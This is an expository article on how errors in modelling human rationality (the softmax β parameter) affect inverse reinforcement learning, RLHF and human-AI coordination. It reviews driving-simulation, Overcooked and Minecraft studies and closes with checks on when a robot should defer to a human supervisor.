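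A single β also fits badly if she is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) keeps β fixed but lets her estimate of what each option is worth start out wrong and improve. It assumes that the total of her estimation errors grows more slowly than the number of choices she makes. If the total is at most the square root of the number of choices, for example, her average error is at most 0.1 over the first 100 choices and 0.01 over the first 10,000. In this model, β describes only the mistakes she still makes once she knows what each option is worth. A modeller who fitted one β to a new supervisor's first month would expect too many errors from her later on.

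The same formula is standard in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a language model on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that developers usually fix one β for all comparisons. It proposes varying β instead, so that judgements likely to be biased count for less. (This paper, like most of the work on learning from behaviour, uses a larger β for a more rational human. The figures here keep to the opposite convention.)

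For two outputs that differ in value by 2, raising β from 2 to 4 reduces the odds that a person picks the better one from 2.7 to 1.6. Her choice becomes weaker evidence, but it still favours the same output. If most people favour longer answers only because they are long, a larger β will slow the model's shift towards long answers during training without reversing it.

### What goes wrong when β is wrong

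Suppose a robot knows how often the owner approves a holiday and wants to work out what it is worth to her. Her approval rate depends only on U_a/β, so an error in β rescales the answer. If U_a and β are both 2, a robot that assumes a β of 1 will conclude that U_a is 1, and a robot that assumes 4 will conclude that it is 4. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same rescaling for tasks with many steps. (*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what someone wants from her actions.)

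Rescaling doesn't change her ranking of the options. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a wrong β alone never changes the inferred order of any two policies. But a wrong β does matter when the robot compares the inferred values with a cost it measures in another way. Suppose the holiday's price to the owner is equivalent to 1.5 on the same scale. The robot should book it, but if it assumed a β of 1, it would value the holiday at only 1 and turn it down.

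These results assume that the robot has seen enough to know her behaviour exactly. If it has seen only a few choices, a wrong β also makes it too confident or too cautious. Suppose U_a is equally likely to be 2 or −2, β is 2, and the owner has approved one holiday. The robot should now be 73% sure that she likes such holidays. It could also buy a non-refundable package, worth 2 to her if she likes them and −10 if she doesn't, but it should do so only if it is at least 83% sure that she does.

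- A robot that assumes a β of 0.5 is 98% sure after one approval. It buys the package, and she loses 1.23 on average.
- A robot that assumes a β of 5 is only 60% sure. It waits for five approvals when two would have been enough.

Here it is safer to overestimate her errors. If the package cost little and the delay cost a lot, underestimating them would be safer.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with simulated demonstrators moving around a grid, at four levels of error from random to perfect. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed more error than there was. Overall, the paper recommends slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality rather than overestimating it. This is a useful default for small samples, although the demonstrators were not people and made only the kind of error the method assumes.

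### Other mistakes in the error model

Skalse and Abate's results for other mistakes are much less reassuring. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. For softmax and any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards, they prove that the result can be inaccurate however small the error in the observed behaviour is.

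This can happen with only two options. An owner who values the seaside 0.01 more than the mountains, with a β of 1, picks the seaside 50.25% of the time. An owner with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. If the robot's estimate of this frequency is off by half a percentage point, it can reverse her ranking. The distance measure treats this as the largest possible mistake because it ignores how strong her preferences are, but she loses only 0.01 in value per holiday. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that typical mistakes do much harm.

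Errors about how much she cares about the future can do more damage. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to her and a cake 1.05, but she counts tomorrow's pleasures at only 90% of today's. Offered an apple today or a cake tomorrow, she leans towards the apple, since the cake is worth 0.945 to her now. A robot that thinks she counts tomorrow at 99% will infer from the same behaviour that the cake is worth about 0.95 to her. If it later has to serve one of them straight away, it will serve the apple, which she likes less.

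A smaller error about her patience would reverse only closer preferences. But Skalse and Abate prove that, if all reward functions are considered possible, an error about her patience or about what her actions lead to, however small, can produce an inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. They suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance may avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't ruled out.

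The robot can also be wrong about which options she had. If she booked the seaside because the mountain hotels were full, a robot without this information will infer that she prefers the sea. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and co-authors (2020), who showed that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

Softmax can be the wrong model of human error, because it treats errors as random and people make the same errors repeatedly. If someone wants to go to bed early but keeps agreeing to one more episode, a softmax model counts each late night as further evidence that she prefers to stay up, so more data only makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

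### Drivers who respond to the car

These theorems concern worst cases, so experiments are needed to measure how large the problem is in practice. In an early experiment, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) put people in a driving simulation with a car that planned around their reactions. They objected in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that self-driving cars usually predicted where other drivers would go and then kept out of their way. Such a car ignores its own effect on other drivers and tends to drive defensively.

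Their car used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function for human drivers. It then chose its actions on the assumption that the human would respond to them by planning optimally for that reward function. This calculation produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. The car merged in front of a human to make her slow down. It blocked two lanes to get her to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first.

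Sadigh and colleagues then let people drive the human's car. They conclude that the results suggest the robot can bring about the changes it aims for.

The human in this model is between a player and a fixed policy. She has her own payoffs and chooses a best reply to the car's actions, but she doesn't try to influence the car. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this research, describes the method as an approximate solution to a leader-follower game, in which the car moves first and the human responds.

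The manoeuvre depends on the human driver responding to the car, but she doesn't have to be fully rational. In an invented example, the car gains 2 if she goes first and loses 0.5 by backing up. If the car thinks she is just as likely to go first whether or not it backs up, it will never back up. If it thinks that backing up raises the probability that she goes first from 0.3 to 0.9, backing up gains it 0.7 on average. A more error-prone driver might respond less, with the probability rising only from 0.4 to 0.7, but the car would still gain 0.1 on average.

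The 2018 journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, dropped the assumption that the car already knows what the driver is like. The car could learn about her driving style or attention by probing, for instance by inching forward at an intersection to see whether she let it through. This worked significantly better than only watching her. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) kept the same order of moves when one car cuts in front of another, but the other car's reply was modeled as a softmax response instead of a best reply.

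### Cooking with strangers

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compared partners who resembled the agent with partners who resembled people. For this cooking experiment, they built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish, which earns both of them 20 points. Most of the five kitchens were laid out so that the cooks would get in each other's way or had to divide the work.

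At the time, the standard way to train a game-playing agent was *self-play*, in which it plays against copies of itself. Self-play had worked very well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, but in a common-payoff game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one example, the agent picks a branch of the game because an ideal partner would then secure 8 points for them both, but the actual partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

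Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. One trained by self-play. Another trained in a small population of agents that played with each other. The third trained with a model of human play, which they built as follows:

1. They recorded pairs of people playing together, with 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen.
2. They split the games into two halves and trained a network on each half to predict a person's next action from the current situation.
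3. They put one network into the game as the agent's partner and treated its actions as part of the environment. They kept the other as a stand-in for a human in later tests.

The human was therefore a fixed policy, so the agent faced a decision problem. The self-play agent's partner, a copy of itself, was closer to a player in an equilibrium, since each copy learned to respond well to the other. But the copies settled on habits that a newcomer wouldn't know. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for her at the top one.

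With the stand-in human, the self-play agents did far worse than with their own copies, and the agent trained on human data did much better than they did. A separate test with a planning algorithm was less encouraging. Planning around a human model worked well when the partner was exactly that model. When the partner was the other network, trained on different games between people, the pair often got stuck in a loop and scored little or nothing. (The planner ignored randomness to save computing time, which made loops more likely.)

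They then recruited 60 people online and assigned each to one kind of agent for all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, its advantage over the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01) was statistically significant.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including some in which people did nothing and many in which they seemed more interested in testing the agent than in cooking. When they put those games back, the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant, but the advantage over self-play narrowly missed the usual cut-off (p = .06). The paper gives p < .01 for the overall difference between agents in the full data, but the reported test statistic corresponds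 to about .02. The tests also appear to treat games as independent observations, although each person played several, which usually makes results look more certain than they are.

The advantage was also smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the self-play agent's habits. In a cramped kitchen, for example, the agent would deliver soup by only one route, and people learned to stay out of the corner it needed. The fixed human model can't adapt in this way, so the simulation overstated how badly self-play would do. An agent trained with such a model also can't learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt.

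The experiment shows that an agent should expect behavior like that of the people it meets. It doesn't show that modeling the human as a fixed policy is better than modeling them as a player, because no agent in the experiment trained with a human model that reasoned about the agent.

Later studies tried to prepare agents for a wider range of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that training with varied partners wasn't enough if they all wanted the same thing. When a human wanted to cook tomato soup, an agent trained with many different onion cooks ignored her and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The paper instead trains agents with partners who have different hidden preferences, including preferences that earn fewer points. This treats the human more like a rational player of unknown type than like one who makes random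 errors. The distinction matters here because an agent that sees her tomatoes as random errors has no reason to change its plan.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents to handle different habits, or conventions, and tested four of the agents with 25 people, because simulated partners wouldn't adapt as people do. In the one kitchen where it compares the agents with an expert human partner, only the agent trained with the paper's own method beat the expert's average of 3.25 (p = 0.045). The researchers then checked 5,000 situations that this agent had met while playing with people, and the person's behaviour clearly matched one of the known conventions in just under half. A model that assigned each person to one convention would therefore often have been wrong.

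*CooT* (2025) also changed the user study by having each participant play with seven agents in each of three kitchens, so the researchers could compare how the agents performed with the same person. In the 2019 study, a skilled group of participants could have made one agent look better than it was.

### Building houses with an assistant

The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, whose assistant learned to help build a house without seeing the plan, compared human models much more directly. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. They then built eight human models, of four kinds:

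- *Noisily rational*, trained by trial and error to build the house, with some randomness that approximates a softmax human.
- *Planning*, which searches for the best actions using a method derived from a champion Go program.
- *Imitation*, a network that predicts what people do next from the recorded sessions.
- *Imitation with planning*, which searches for good actions but favours the ones that a person would be likely to take.

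The last two kinds each came in three versions, trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The table gives the results for the versions trained on both.

| Human model | Error in predicting people building alone | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
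| Real people | | 80% |

The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what the person did. If the logarithms are natural, 1.98 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and 12.23 to about one in 200,000. The noisily rational model therefore almost always assigned a very low probability to what people did. It also built the house far faster than they did. The pure imitation model predicted individual actions best but finished too little of the house, apparently because its small mistakes accumulated.

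Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all the other models. The assistants trained with the noisily rational and planning models did worst, and those trained with imitation plus planning did best. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the choice of error model changes what a robot learns to do. But the partners were all simulated. The study also used only one amount of randomness for the noisily rational human, so a noisily rational model fitted to the recordings might have done better.

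They chose the assistant trained with the combined imitation-and-planning model for a study with 16 new participants. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate the recorded human helper, and with an expert human, in an order that varied to balance out the effect of practice. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they gave these average ratings for helpfulness, with 90% confidence intervals:

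| Assistant | Rating |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a helper | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| Trained with the human model | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant trained on the human model than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other wrong ones itself.

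Formally, the human in this study is a player who shares the assistant's payoffs, but the calculations treat her as a fixed policy. That policy still responds to the assistant, because the network uses what has happened so far in the session. An optimal human could ignore that history, but without memory of it, the network's error in predicting the people in the recordings rose from 1.89 to 2.13.

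The recordings also give a rough idea of how much people change when they have help. The imitation model trained only on solo sessions had an error of 2.15 in predicting people with an assistant, compared with 2.06 for the model trained on assisted sessions. The difference is small, but it comes from a handful of people who all had the same human helper. An AI assistant that behaved very differently from him could change their behaviour more. Training with the fixed policy still produced an assistant that helped real people, so their reactions can't have differed from that policy enough to ruin the result. But the study didn't include an assistant trained with a model of a human who reasons about the assistant's strategy, so it can't show what such a model would have added.

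### Checks a modeller can run

Computing the robot's best choice across the plausible range of β shows whether a better estimate is needed. The supervisor who judged 200 actions had an estimated β of 1.9, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 2.7. Suppose a robot's belief about U_a has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. It should defer if β is below 2 and act otherwise, so the data don't determine which it should do. But the decision hardly matters, because the wrong choice would lower the supervisor's average utility by no more than about 0.12 anywhere in the interval. If the mean were 0.2, the robot should defer at any β up to 10, so a better estimate wouldn't change its decision.

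The same 200 answers also fit a constant error rate of 23.5%, but this model and the softmax model predict very different error rates at larger stakes. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, so that acting at once is worth 8. The softmax model predicts that she will be wrong about once in 200 decisions, which makes deferring to her worth 8.95. With the constant error rate, deferring is worth only 6.65. The robot should therefore ask her if the softmax model is right, and act alone if the error rate is constant. To find out which model is right, the modeller should watch her make some decisions at stakes near 10, because collecting more answers at stakes of 1 and 3 would be slower.

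When the robot learns from a simulated human, the modeller should also test it with one that it didn't train with, as in the cooking and Minecraft studies. The cooking planner seemed excellent until it was paired with a slightly different model of the same population. If the human chooses from menus, the modeller should also add and remove options, since a decoy can shift her choices in ways that no softmax model allows.

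At the crossing, a designer who had watched people meet only yielding robots could not have discovered that they would respond differently to robots that go. Designers can detect such differences by randomly assigning people to robots that behave differently and comparing their responses to the same actions.

For example, suppose one robot asks about everything and another asks only when it is unsure, and people stop 160 of 200 harmful actions with the first and 180 of 200 with the second. The difference of ten percentage points is nearly three standard errors, so the modeller should let π depend on how often the robot asks. With only 20 harmful actions for each robot, a difference of this size could easily be chance, and a non-significant result would be poor evidence that the asking rate has no effect.

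The modeller also has to know which actions were harmful, which again requires telling the supervisor's errors from her goals. The simplest solution is to plant some actions whose value nobody disputes, such as a booking for the wrong month. But too many of these will make the supervisor suspicious, and she may then check more carefully during the test than she will afterwards.
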